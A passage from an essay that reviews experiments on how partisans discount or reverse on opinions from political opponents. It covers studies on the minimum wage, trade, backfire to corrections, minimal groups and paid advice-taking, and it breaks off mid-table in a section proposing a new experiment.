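When people learn only where a party stands on a policy, they have no argument to assess and must decide what to infer from its position. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, by Fowler and Howell (2023), found that partisans take the other side's position into account when they also know their own party's position and can answer on a continuous scale instead of just for or against.

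Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, repeated Fowler and Howell's minimum wage experiment, using an earlier version of their study. The 1,210 partisans read that Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic leader, supported one minimum wage and that Mitch McConnell, a Republican leader, supported another. Hertz randomly varied the two figures and asked participants what they thought the minimum wage should be. Their answers rose by 22 cents for each extra dollar their own party's leader supported and by the same amount for each extra dollar the opposing leader supported, so there was no outgroup discount.

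The results for other issues were less clear. Hertz also asked about spending on infrastructure and national security, and at first neither leader's position had a statistically significant effect. Many answers were implausible, so Hertz tried removing the most extreme ones, almost a fifth of the total. On infrastructure, each extra trillion dollars that participants' own leader supported then raised their preferred spending by $433 billion, and each extra trillion that the opposing leader supported raised it by $239 billion. On national security, only their own leader's position had a significant effect. Across the survey's issues, the outgroup discount therefore ranged from nothing to nearly half of the weight, or possibly all of it.

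These figures may exaggerate how far people trust the opposing leader's judgement. People's answers can shift towards a number even if they have no reason to think it informative, which psychologists call anchoring. To test for this, researchers would need to show some participants the same numbers from a source unconnected to either party.

Simple endorsements often have a different effect. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock, 2025) reanalyses five experiments from Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz's book *The Power of Partisanship*. One experiment described free vaccines for all as supported by Biden, Trump or neither. Democrats liked the policy more if Biden supported it and less if Trump did, and Republicans did the reverse. Coppock notes that experiments over the past two decades have repeatedly found this pattern, although in one of the book's experiments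 the effect was clear for only one of four policies.

Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) directly compared endorsements with other messages. These included information about how contagious people might be, which they tested for its effect on plans to get a booster shot. Some endorsements divided the parties, some were counterproductive overall, and some had no effect. When information had an effect, it moved supporters of both parties by similar amounts.

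As Coppock points out, people who turn against a policy because their opponents support it may be using that support to work out what the policy contains, not rejecting evidence. A Democrat who knows little about a tax plan might infer from Republican support that it would lower taxes for the rich. Someone who also knows the Democratic leader's position, or can see the figures, has less need to guess. This may be why partisans moved towards the minimum wage that the opposing leader backed, but away from policies they knew mainly by who supported them.

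People's policy preferences also depend on what they want, and opponents may want different things. A Democrat could like a tax plan less after learning that Republicans support it, but still trust a Republican's estimate of how much money it would raise.

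## The view that people take the other side's opinion as a reason to think the opposite

People sometimes seem to treat the other side's opinion as a reason to think the opposite, instead of ignoring it. For example, someone with no strong view on a trade agreement might turn against it because a person they find objectionable recommends it. Researchers have found such reversals mostly when asking people what they support or like, and rarely when asking them what is true.

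### A trade message from someone with the wrong view on abortion

*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2026) reports experiments with about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, run in the summer of 2024, participants first gave their views on abortion. All but a control group then read a short message about whether the United States should join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. In one version, the speaker promised new jobs and lower prices, while in another, the speaker warned that joining would destroy jobs. Some participants read only about trade, while others also read the speaker's view that abortion should always be allowed, or that the law should forbid or strongly discourage it. Everyone then said whether they supported joining.

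The table shows the difference in support between each group and the control group, in percentage points.

| Message | Trade message alone | With an abortion stance the reader shared | With an abortion stance the reader opposed |
|--|--|--|--|
| For joining | +2 | +4 | −11 |
| Against joining | −48 | −48 | −28 |

An abortion stance that readers opposed cut the effect of the pro-trade message by 13 points and the effect of the anti-trade message by 20. A stance they shared added almost nothing to either effect, and neither small difference was statistically significant. The pattern was the same for pro-life and pro-choice readers.

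Only the pro-trade message backfired, leaving support for the agreement 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing. The anti-trade message still persuaded readers who objected to the speaker's view on abortion, though less than it persuaded others. If those readers had taken everything the speaker said as a reason to think the opposite, the anti-trade message would have increased their support for the agreement.

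The two messages probably had different results because the pro-trade message was much weaker. When Bonomi asked 844 other participants about the agreement before they read any message, about 84% already supported joining, so the pro-trade message had little room to raise support. Bonomi also analysed the answers on a log-odds scale that takes account of how strongly people supported or opposed joining. On that scale, the objectionable stance reduced each message's effect by about 0.83 units. Without the stance, the pro-trade message raised support by only 0.16 units, so the reduction left support below its starting point. The anti-trade message lowered support by 2.25 units without the stance and kept most of that effect with it.

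Discounting alone cannot explain the reversal. If readers had given the pro-trade message no weight, they would have lost the 0.16 units and ended up level with the control group, but they lost about five times as much. Either they took the speaker's recommendation as evidence against joining, or they were reacting to something other than evidence. The first response would be reasonable only if such speakers were wrong more often than chance.

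The reaction depended on one person holding both views. In a follow-up, pro-choice participants read the pro-trade passage alone or with a pro-life passage. Adding the pro-life passage reduced the effect on support by 11 points if both passages came from the same speaker, but made almost no difference if they came from different speakers. The reaction therefore wasn't simply a bad mood from reading about abortion. Readers also weren't just using abortion to guess the speaker's party, since Bonomi described the speakers in the follow-up as non-partisan, and independents in the main experiment reacted about as strongly as other participants.

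A second experiment paired a proposal to cut income taxes and raise value-added tax with a call to ban transgender people from adopting children. Opponents of the ban who read both were 8 points less likely to support the tax reform than opponents who read only about taxes. Supporters of the ban were no more likely to support the reform after reading both than after reading only about taxes. Bonomi did not report a comparison with people who had read nothing, so this is a second case of lost persuasion but cannot show reversal.

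### Why agreement should have helped

Sharing the reader's view on abortion did not make a speaker more persuasive. This counts against the simple explanation that people trust speakers who share their values and distrust those who don't. If that were the reason, agreement should have helped, since readers might take a speaker's view on abortion as a sign of how well informed the speaker is, or of whether the speaker wants the same things they do.

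Readers who see only the trade message do not know what the speaker thinks about abortion. According to the trust account, their confidence in the recommendation should be an average of two possibilities:

p(unknown) = λ × p(ally) + (1 − λ) × p(opponent)

Here p is the reader's confidence that the recommendation is right, and λ is the probability that the speaker shares the reader's view on abortion. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if learning that the speaker is an opponent lowers the reader's confidence, learning that the speaker is an ally must raise it.

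The expected gain depends on λ. Bonomi asked some people who had read only the pro-trade message to guess whether its author agreed with them about abortion. About 40% of those who guessed said probably not, which suggests a λ of about 0.6. If support changes in proportion to confidence, the 13-point loss implies a gain of about 9 points when the speaker is an ally, and the 20-point loss implies a gain of about 14. The actual gains were about 2 points and less than 1 point.

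High initial support might explain why agreement added so little to the pro-trade message. It can't explain the result for the anti-trade message, because there were still plenty of trade supporters to persuade. The extreme abortion statements are a bigger problem. Bonomi classified people as pro-choice if they opposed strict restrictions, but the pro-choice speaker wanted no restrictions. Some readers whom Bonomi counted as allies may have had reservations about the speaker, which would have reduced any gain in trust. Bonomi also accepts that more complex trust models could fit the results.

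Bonomi's preferred explanation is that moral disagreement makes readers see the speaker as a member of an outgroup. The speaker's position on trade then begins to look typical of that group, and readers move away from it to keep their distance. In the model:

log odds of following the recommendation = log odds on its merits + η × d

A negative d means the position seems more typical of the outgroup than of the reader's own group, and η reflects how strongly the reader's group identity is engaged. In the main version of the model, η is zero unless the speaker and reader disagree morally, so moral agreement has no effect. The model also explains why the effect disappeared with separate speakers, since nothing linked the trade agreement to the other group in that case.

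However, the experiments did not measure η or what readers thought the outgroup typically believed. Bonomi's model assumes the difference between agreement and disagreement, so it shows only that distancing could have produced the results.

### Endorsements by opposing leaders

Leaders can provoke similar reactions just by endorsing a policy. For *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures during the 2008 presidential campaign. The Democratic candidate, Barack Obama, and his Republican opponent, John McCain, had taken the same position on each issue. Some participants read only the policy, while others also learned that Obama or McCain supported it, according to Nicholson's later summary in the American Journal of Political Science (2014).

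McCain's endorsement made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy, and Obama's had the same effect on Republicans. Neither candidate's endorsement increased support within his own party. In another experiment, President George W. Bush's endorsement likewise turned Democrats against a policy without persuading Republicans.

The parties' names did not have the same effect as the leaders' names. If people were only using endorsements to work out whether a policy was liberal or conservative, a party's name should have helped them too. People may have reacted more strongly to politicians because they disliked them personally.

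An opposing leader's endorsement does not always push people away. When Hertz told participants where both parties' leaders stood on the minimum wage, the participants moved their answers towards the opposing leader's figure as well as their own leader's. Nicholson's participants learned only one candidate's position. Those who learned the opposing candidate's position might have reacted differently if they had known that their own candidate agreed with it.

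### Clothes, chocolates and charities

An opponent's support for a policy might tell people something about the policy, but an opponent's liking for a chocolate bar seems a poor reason to dislike it. *Politically Contaminated Clothes, Chocolates, and Charities* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2024) describes four experiments with representative samples of Swedish adults. Sweden had eight parties in parliament, and the researchers treated the party each participant liked least as the outgroup. About half of the participants liked the nationalist Sweden Democrats least.

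In the first experiment, 638 people rated clothes in photographs that hid the wearer's face, then rated them again after seeing who wore them. Ratings of design and colour each fell by 3.7 points on a 100-point scale when the wearer was a politician from the participant's least-liked party. The price participants would pay for identical clothes barely changed.

The results of the second experiment, with 813 people, were less clear. Participants rated chocolate bars twice. Before the second rating, some learned that supporters of their least-liked party especially liked certain bars. Their ratings of those bars fell by 0.8 points, while a control group's rose by 1.1, perhaps because seeing the bars again made people like them more. But their ratings of bars not linked to any party fell behind the control group's by about as much. Thinking about a party they disliked just beforehand may have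 made participants less enthusiastic about chocolate in general.

Participants also didn't come to prefer bars that their opponents disliked, as they should have if they took their opponents' tastes as a reason to think the opposite. They rated those bars lower than the control group did, too. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that the results were unclear partly because chocolate matters less to people's identities than clothes do. Russia had also just invaded Ukraine, which may have brought Swedes closer together.

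In the third experiment, 1,239 people divided real donations between pairs of charities. Across seven choices, the control group chose the more popular charity 4.84 times on average. People who learned that supporters of their least-liked party preferred that charity chose it 4.43 times. The effect disappeared when participants learned that supporters of their favourite party preferred it too. Learning only about their favourite party's supporters also made no difference, so opponents' preferences again had more influence than allies'.

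### The dispute over backfire

The idea that people become more convinced of a falsehood when someone corrects it owes much to five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with American students in 2005 and 2006. The students read mock news articles in which politicians made dubious claims, and some articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, corrections strengthened the mistaken belief among people already inclined to hold it. In one of these, conservatives who read that American forces had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that they had.

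Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that journalists and researchers exaggerated these results, and that later work found such effects "extremely rare in practice". In the largest of the later tests, Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire. An earlier version of their study, which Poynter (2016) described, had found backfire on one of 36 issues, again Iraqi weapons, but the effect disappeared when they simplified the correction's wording. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals and 83% among conservatives.

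Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for reversals in opinions as well as factual beliefs. In one of their three experiments, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some first saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, suggesting that gun laws either saved lives or did the opposite. The other two experiments dealt with the minimum wage and the death penalty. Guess and Coppock estimated the effects separately for people who started on each side of the issue, and 23 of the 24 estimates were in the direction of the information.

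A few people could still have moved the other way despite those averages. If many had done so, opinions should have become more spread out. Guess and Coppock found little sign of this in the gun control and death penalty experiments, although they regard the test as only partly informative.

Most of these experiments tested unwelcome information, not opinions from an outgroup. People who accept a correction in a news article might still reject it from a political opponent. *Processing political misinformation* comes closer to testing this, because its experiments corrected false claims by Donald Trump and varied who gave the correction. It reports that neither experiment produced a backfire and that the source of the correction mattered less than the researchers had expected. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, also conclude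 that neither disliking someone nor disagreeing strongly with them pushes people's opinions in the opposite direction.

The lack of backfire does not contradict Nicholson's results, because Guess and Coppock distinguish the effects of information from experiments in which endorsements move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions on policy.

### Changing a belief and avoiding an association

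People can accept what an opponent says and still not want to be on the opponent's side. Porter and Wood (2024) conclude in *Factual corrections* that corrections make beliefs more accurate but usually have little or no effect on related attitudes. Nyhan describes people who accept an awkward fact but explain it in a way that suits their politics, for example by blaming the other party.

The fourth Swedish experiment suggests that some reversals come from a wish to avoid being associated with the other side. Erlandsson and colleagues asked 1,295 people to choose between 20 pairs of charities, chocolates or fruits. The control group chose the more popular option 13.3 times on average. The average fell to 11.7 among people who knew that supporters of their least-liked party preferred that option, and to 10.4 among those who also had an audience of four people who shared their party preferences.

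The observers gave participants no new information about the fruit or the charities, so the further drop probably occurred because participants cared how their choices would look. But the observers were only animated faces, and participants did not report feeling significantly more watched. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Being watched also can't explain the drop among people who chose in private, though they may have wanted to avoid the association for their own sake.

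Similar motives could affect survey answers. Nyhan notes that Democrats and Republicans disagree less about facts when they can earn money for correct answers, though it is unclear whether payment makes them more honest or just more careful. Molleman and colleagues, who paid for accurate predictions, found no significant extra tendency to move away from counter-partisans. Bonomi and Nicholson asked people which policies they supported, which has no correct answer, so they could not have paid for accuracy.

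Hostility might also make reversals more likely. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence could drive people apart where opponents routinely insult each other. Support for this idea is limited so far, because hostility in Kim's experiment weakened the average effect of unwelcome evidence but did not reverse it.

A good argument can also outweigh a reader's reaction to the person making it, as the anti-trade message did in Bonomi's experiment. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes something similar in an experiment where participants read arguments that their own party's leaders opposed. Participants treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. The experiment involved leaders from the participants' own party, but people may combine an opponent's identity and arguments in the same way. If so, reversals should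 be most common when an opponent gives weak reasons or none.

Researchers could repeat the trade experiment and pay participants to forecast how joining the agreement would affect employment. This would separate participants who believe the opposite of what the speaker says from those who only want to avoid siding with the speaker. The first group would forecast fewer jobs than the control group. The second would forecast about the same number as the control group but be less willing to support the agreement.

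## What causes the discount: the group label, the disagreement or supposed incompetence

A Democrat who gives a Republican's estimate less weight than a fellow Democrat's may dislike siding with a Republican. The Democrat may also be reacting to disagreement, either about the estimate or about other things the Republican has said. Or the Democrat may believe that Republicans are worse at the task. In ordinary life these causes are hard to tell apart, because the same people belong to the other group, disagree and are thought to be less competent. Researchers have separated them by inventing groups, hiding labels, paying people more for accuracy and telling them how accurate each side is.

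### Groups formed by chance

In *Copy the In-group*, Montrey and Shultz isolated the effect of the group label by randomly assigning 540 adults to one of two colours, so that members of a group had nothing else in common. In the experiment's game, described by Sanchez (2022) in *Even completely arbitrary group membership has a surprisingly strong influence*, participants guessed which of two nests a simulated rabbit had chosen. Before guessing, they saw what three earlier players had chosen and could also use a machine that was right two thirds of the time.

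When participants' guesses agreed with those of earlier players, 62% of the agreements were with players of their own colour. But participants had also looked at their own colour in 61% of cases, so about 61% of agreements would have been with their own colour even if participants had been equally willing to agree with everyone they looked at. On these averages, nearly all of the bias came from whom participants looked at, and hardly any from discounting what the other colour had chosen.

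In a second experiment, Montrey and Shultz varied how many earlier players each participant could observe. The share of agreements that were with the participant's own colour fell from 71% with one player to 65% with two, 60% with three and 56% with four. They conclude that people favour their own group more when information is scarce. Someone who can observe only one player has to choose a colour, so even a slight preference decides which one they pick, while someone who can observe four can easily include both colours.

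Most participants in the first experiment did not rate their own colour group as more reliable, before or after the game. In the second, even people who rated their own group as less competent tended to copy it. People can therefore favour their own group without thinking the other incompetent, unless participants were unaware of their real opinions or hid them to seem fair. But the two groups were equally good at the game, so participants lost nothing by favouring their own. Montrey told Sanchez that a key question is whether people would still do this if it were riskier or they had more to lose.

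Belonging to a new group can affect how even young children judge evidence. In *Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence*, Confer, Champ and colleagues (2025) studied 262 children aged four to six, some of whom joined one of two groups while others joined neither. Those in a group found evidence for its belief more convincing. Because the groups were new, the children had had little opportunity to learn that one knew more than the other.

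Long-time party supporters are harder to study because they may have learned different things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* explains that people in different parties could judge claims differently because they consume different media or because they want to reach different conclusions. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups themselves. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* reports that 1,400 Americans more readily accepted information that suited the group researchers had assigned them to.

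Both results concern information that suits a group, whoever provides it. They show that belonging to a group can affect how people judge evidence, but not that people discount a statement because an outsider made it.

### Disagreement without a label

People also treat disagreement differently from agreement when no groups are involved. Kappes and colleagues (2020) found that people made less use of the strength of others' opinions when those opinions contradicted their own. For example, a stranger who is certain that an estimate is wrong should usually have more influence than one who only suspects it, but people seem to notice such differences in certainty more when strangers agree with them.

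Opponents disagree with a person more often than allies do, so a tendency to discount differing opinions could be mistaken for an outgroup discount. The election experiment avoided this problem by keeping both parties' advice equally far from participants' own predictions.

Disagreeing with a speaker about one subject can also reduce their influence when they speak about another. The programs in the shape-sorting experiment gave political answers but had no party labels, and the speakers in the follow-up to Bonomi's trade experiment were non-partisan. In both cases, people responded less favourably to sources whose other views they rejected.

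Distrusting someone after a disagreement can be reasonable, because a surprising statement is some evidence that the speaker is unreliable. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) tested whether people distrust unwelcome messages for other reasons, using messages that gave no such evidence. Participants estimated the answer to a factual question by choosing the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate.

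Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies, and it says the answer is higher. A truthful source would say this if the answer were higher, and a lying source would say it if the answer were lower. The participant considers each possibility 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1, and the message should not change the participant's opinion of the source. The same is true if the source says the answer is lower.

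Someone who trusts the source more after one message than after the other must be responding to something besides the evidence. Thaler found that people's politics biased their judgements of the sources on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. Since the messages differed only in what they claimed, neither a party label nor a poor reputation can explain the bias. Some of the distrust between partisans may therefore be distrust of unwelcome claims, which they would also feel if a stranger made them.

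### The same words under a different label

A party label can still affect how people judge reasons when the words are identical. *The partisan penalty* reports four studies in which 4,406 participants rated the quality of reasons for and against various political positions. In the first three, participants rated the other party's reasons as weaker, even when the people giving those reasons shared the participants' position. Disagreement about the position could not have caused this, but Democrats and Republicans may support the same policy for different reasons, and participants may have disliked the reasons themselves.

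The fourth study ruled that out by presenting the same reason under different party labels. People's ratings reversed when the researchers swapped the labels. Exploratory analyses suggested that the penalty was smaller among people who felt warmer towards the other party, and larger when disagreement made people angry. The label and the disagreement may therefore reinforce each other.

People may distrust a messenger and still be influenced by the message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports how Americans responded to messages about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a co-partisan messenger 1.03 points more than a counter-partisan one, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Their support for the technology differed by only 0.37 and 0.41 points between the two messengers. Studies that ask people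 whom they trust may therefore find larger effects than studies that measure whether they change their minds.

Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, hid the labels on news articles to see how much the labels affected people's behaviour. In the week before the 2020 election, 1,005 Americans predicted the unemployment rate and the ranking of the country's public health system in September 2021, depending on who won, with $10 for each correct prediction. Before revising a prediction, they could read one of two articles and spend some of a $3 allowance to improve their chance of getting the one they preferred.

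When one article came from a neutral outlet and the other from an outlet on the opposing side, 38% of participants paid to avoid the opposing outlet. Participants spent an average of 14.9% of their allowance on avoiding it. When the researchers hid the outlets' names, the average fell to 7.4%, so the label accounted for about half of the avoidance. Participants could still see the headlines and short previews, which may explain the rest.

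Participants spent only 2.8% of the allowance to get an article from their own side instead of a neutral one, an amount not statistically different from zero. They seem to have avoided opponents more than they sought allies. This resembles the trade experiment, where rejecting a reader's view on abortion hurt a speaker a lot, while sharing it barely helped.

In another part of the study, participants all read one left-leaning and one right-leaning article and could then revise their predictions. Hiding the outlets' names made no measurable difference to the revisions. However, about two thirds of participants kept their original predictions, so there were few revisions for the names to affect.

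### Mistaken beliefs about competence

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, tested whether partisans discount each other's advice because they dislike taking it or because they think it is worse. In January and February 2021, 1,605 left-leaning Democrats and 1,601 right-leaning Republicans judged ten news headlines with little or no political content, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), saw another participant's rating, and then rated the headline again. They could earn more the closer their ratings came to the average rating of three professional fact-checkers.

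The adviser was either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump. In both cases, the advice matched the fact-checkers' rating, rounded to a whole number, so participants would have earned the most by copying it. The researchers could use real advisers because supporters of both parties had given these ratings in a pilot study.

Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican (p < 0.0001). The difference was about 0.08 on a measure that divides how far someone moved by their starting distance from the advice plus one, or about a quarter of a point for a Democrat who started two points away. Republicans showed no reliable difference between advisers (p = 0.46).

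Some participants could earn at most one cent for the second rating, while others could earn up to $10, falling to $8 if they were one point off and $2 if they were two points off. The larger reward did not significantly shrink the gap between the two advisers (p = 0.51). If Democrats had thought that the Republicans were right but disliked agreeing with them, the chance to earn several dollars should have persuaded some to agree.

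This result is less decisive than the large sample suggests. Judging by the estimate and its p-value, higher stakes could have cut the gap by about half. The larger bonus also had only a modest effect on advice-taking in general. It significantly increased the weight on advice, but not the main measure of how far people moved. And $10 may not be enough to overcome a strong dislike, as Zhang and Rand acknowledge.

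Participants' beliefs about the two parties provide more direct evidence. Participants judged whether Republicans or Democrats had done better overall in 100 pairs of voters from an earlier study, and said how confident they were. Both groups favoured their own side, but Democrats did so much more strongly. When estimating the probability that their own side had done better, the most left-wing participants gave figures about 11 percentage points higher than the most right-wing participants did.

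The Democrats were mistaken, at least about the people in this experiment, because each party's first ratings missed the fact-checkers' rating by an average of 2.05 points. Raising the reward for an accurate answer from one cent to $10 did not change what participants said about the parties, so they were probably not just expressing loyalty to their own party.

Participants also revised their beliefs when given new evidence. The researchers told them that one party had done better in 17 of 20 pairs taken from the 100. Participants' beliefs moved about 19 percentage points in the other party's favour when they were told it had done better, and about 12 points in their own party's favour when they were told it had. People determined to think badly of their opponents would presumably have resisted the unwelcome news. The larger shift does not show that participants preferred news favouring the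 other party, since people who were already confident in their own side had less room to become more so.

Participants received the feedback only after they had finished rating the headlines, so the experiment did not test whether Democrats would take more of Republicans' advice after learning that Republicans were competent. The evidence that supposed incompetence caused the discount is that Democrats strongly believed in their own superiority and discounted Republicans' advice, while Republicans showed little of either tendency.

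A sincere belief can also come from bias. Someone who dislikes Republicans might have concluded too quickly that they judge news badly, and might now sincerely act on that belief. Higher stakes would not reveal the bias, because the person would expect to lose money by listening to Republicans. Zhang and Rand accept that motivated reasoning may have helped form the beliefs they measured.

### When both sides are equally accurate

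If people discount opponents only because they consider them incompetent, learning that the two sides are equally accurate should end the discount. Bauer and colleagues tested this three months after their election study, when 740 of the participants returned for a guessing game. A computer chose either a green cup, which held two green marbles and one yellow, or a yellow cup, which held two yellow marbles and one green. Participants earned $1 if they guessed which cup it had chosen.

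In each round, participants saw one marble from the cup and learned the guesses of two other people, who had each also seen one marble from the same cup. A marble's colour matches the cup's two thirds of the time, and 67% of the other people's guesses were right. A guess was therefore about as informative as a marble, with a likelihood ratio of about 2, so participants should have followed the majority among their own marble and the two guesses.

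Seeing a green marble made participants 28 percentage points more likely to guess the green cup. A co-partisan's guess of green made them 20 points more likely to do so, and a counter-partisan's made them 15 points more likely, so ingroup guesses had about a third more influence than outgroup guesses. But participants also trusted their own marble more than anyone's guess, and the 8-point gap between the marble and a co-partisan's guess was larger than the 5-point gap between ingroup and outgroup guesses.

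The discount sometimes cost participants money. When both guesses contradicted their marble, they rightly changed their minds 66% of the time if the guesses came from co-partisans, but only 60% of the time if they came from counter-partisans. When only one guess contradicted the marble, they should have stayed with the marble. They wrongly abandoned it 27% of the time if that guess came from a co-partisan and 17.5% of the time if it came from a counter-partisan, so their greater distrust of opponents made them more accurate in those rounds.

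Before the game, participants estimated that people in their own party had been right more often than people in the other party, by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that the parties had been equally accurate. Participants who were told this gave ingroup guesses about 7 points more weight than outgroup guesses, compared with about 5 points among those who were not. The increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the decrease one would expect if supposed incompetence caused the discount.

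Another part of the game suggests that participants did not ignore the message. In this part, they would see either a marble or one person's guess, and could spend some of a 40-cent allowance to change the odds. The table shows the average share of the allowance they spent to raise their chance of seeing the marble.

| Alternative to seeing the marble | Not told about accuracy | Told that both parties were equally accurate |
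|--|--|--|
| A co-partisan's guess | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| A counter-partisan's guess | 14.9% | 13.7% |

People who received the message almost stopped paying to avoid co-partisans' guesses, which suggests that they understood it. But they kept paying to avoid counter-partisans' guesses, even though these were just as good.

Nobody who cared only about the prize should have paid. Paying ten cents raised the chance of seeing the marble instead of the other person's guess by 10 percentage points. Even if that guess had been pure noise, seeing the marble would have raised the chance of winning $1 only from 50% to 67%, so the 10-point increase was worth less than two cents.

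Bauer and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "source utility", a liking or dislike for a source regardless of how accurate its information is or how welcome its content. The results in the table fit this explanation, but some of the spending must have had another cause, because participants initially paid to avoid co-partisans' guesses too. They may have preferred to rely on their own evidence, or misjudged what the marble was worth.

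The dislike was stronger in some participants than in others. When the researchers randomly divided participants into a "circle" group and a "triangle" group and asked them to share money between two strangers, 59% split it equally and 37% favoured a member of their own group. This 37% avoided outgroup information more strongly in the other tasks. An average discount may therefore come largely from a minority who are sensitive to groups of any kind. However, people who updated their beliefs in favour of their own side in the election study were no more likely than others to do so in the guessing game.

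According to Bauer and colleagues, Dekel and Shayo (2023) found a similar pattern outside the United States. Dekel and Shayo studied political beliefs just after a contentious Israeli election in 2021, then used British participants to examine how expertise affects learning from others. When participants could learn from others, they followed their own group significantly more than the outgroup, and individuals again differed in how they behaved.

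Kim also found evidence that feelings matter. Participants responded less to unwelcome evidence after writing about why they disliked the other party. They learned nothing new about anyone's competence from the writing task, though it may have reminded them of reasons they already had for distrust.

The experiments with headlines and marbles seem to support opposite conclusions, but they tested different things. In the headline experiment, Zhang and Rand made ignoring good advice more expensive by offering larger prizes, but they did not measure advice-taking after correcting people's beliefs. In the marble experiment, Bauer and colleagues removed a reason for thinking the advice was worse, but they did not offer larger prizes. The gap remained in both experiments. People could have had both a mistaken belief and a mild dislike, and which mattered more may have depended on the task.

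They might also have been acting out of habit. People who have relied on their own side for years may do so automatically, without considering the money at stake or a message about accuracy. Repeated experience should change such a habit more easily than one announcement would.

### Learning from repeated feedback

Experiments have found large changes in whom people trust when they can learn from experience which sources are reliable. In *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions* (Lois, Tsakas and Riedl, 2023), Democrats and Republicans repeatedly made an estimate, received information from a supporter of their own party or the other one, and revised the estimate. As in *Facts Over Partisanship*, supporters of both parties were biased at first, but the bias faded or reversed with experience.

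That paper describes three experiments and appears to be an expanded version of the same work, so the two should not count as independent confirmations. It adds that people learned equally well whether or not they earned money for accuracy, whether the messages were political or neutral, and whether the sources were partisan or neutral. The main obstacle to learning was uncertainty about how reliable the sources were.

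Paying extra for accuracy made no difference, which is consistent with the headline experiment, and the initial bias may have been a first guess about who would be right. If participants had disliked following the other party in itself, some of the bias should have persisted, particularly when they earned nothing extra for accuracy. People who disliked the other party most did start out more biased, which suggests that dislike had shaped their first guess.

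Bauer and colleagues' participants may have kept their bias because they were told once that the parties were equally accurate, rather than seeing repeated evidence about individual sources. They also had less incentive to drop it. People who keep following an unreliable source over a reliable one make many mistakes, but they lose little by favouring their own side when both sides are equally accurate. In the marble game, participants were about 6 percentage points less likely to follow two counter-partisans than two co-partisans who contradicted them. Following the pair raised the chance of winning $1 from 33% to 67%, so this difference cost participants an average of about two cents a round.

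Real news readers rarely get such clear feedback. They may have to rely on fact-checkers they also distrust, who sometimes contradict their political views. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports two experiments in which 735 people judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, received a fact-check after each and then judged the headline again. They changed their beliefs about the headlines almost as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, but followed the rule less closely when the content was politically charged.

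Their trust in the sources was harder to change. Party labels on the sources made people worse at learning which source to trust, as did fact-checks that went against their politics. So someone might accept that a story from the other side was true, yet remain almost as suspicious of the outlet that published it. By contrast, *Facts Over Partisanship* found that people learned about partisan sources as well as they did about neutral ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the fact-checks were themselves politically welcome or unwelcome, so people could dismiss them along with the source.

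### Why different parties discount more in different studies

In the election experiment, mainly Republicans discounted the other side, while in Zhang and Rand's experiment only Democrats did. Chance could explain the Republican result, because the difference between the parties was small and uncertain. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the Democratic result, because the effect of political leaning on the discount was significant (p = 0.0002) in a sample more than ten times as large. Other studies, including Lois and colleagues' and the one on solar geoengineering, have found biases in both parties.

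If supposed incompetence causes the discount, which party discounts more should depend on the task. In Zhang and Rand's study, Democrats believed they were better than Republicans at judging news, while Republicans were much less confident that they were better than Democrats. The two parties may have had different opinions about who was better at predicting elections. For example, polls had underestimated Trump's support in several important states in 2016, which could have made Republicans suspicious of Democrats' predictions in 2020. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same people how competent their opponents are at several tasks and then measuring how much they discount advice on each.

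The labels also differed. The election experiment identified participants by party, but Zhang and Rand described the Republican adviser as a Trump voter. Their study began on 12 January 2021, six days after Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol. Many Democrats may have reacted more strongly to a Trump voter that month than they would have to a Republican at another time. Republicans had no equally recent reason to react against a Biden voter.

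The Republicans in the study may also have been unusual. Online survey panels tend to lean left, and Zhang and Rand struggled to find enough right-leaning Republicans. Their first platform at one point supplied fewer than 20 a day, so they turned to a second one. Republicans who regularly take surveys alongside many Democrats may be less suspicious of Democrats than other Republicans are.

These explanations all imply that the asymmetry depends on the circumstances, so a study of one task, one kind of label and one period would be a poor basis for saying that Democrats or Republicans are generally worse at listening to the other side.

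### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of dislike, disagreement and supposed incompetence, researchers would need to vary all three in the same experiment. Participants could estimate nonpolitical quantities and then see an adviser's estimate that always differed from their own by the same amount. Each adviser would have a randomly chosen party label, or none, and an opinion on abortion that the participant either shared or rejected. Participants would sometimes also see how many of 20 earlier questions the adviser had answered correctly.

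The table shows when each cause, acting alone, would lead people to give one adviser less weight than another.

| How the two advisers differ | Dislike of the other party | Disagreement about abortion | Supposed incompetence |
|--|--|--|--|
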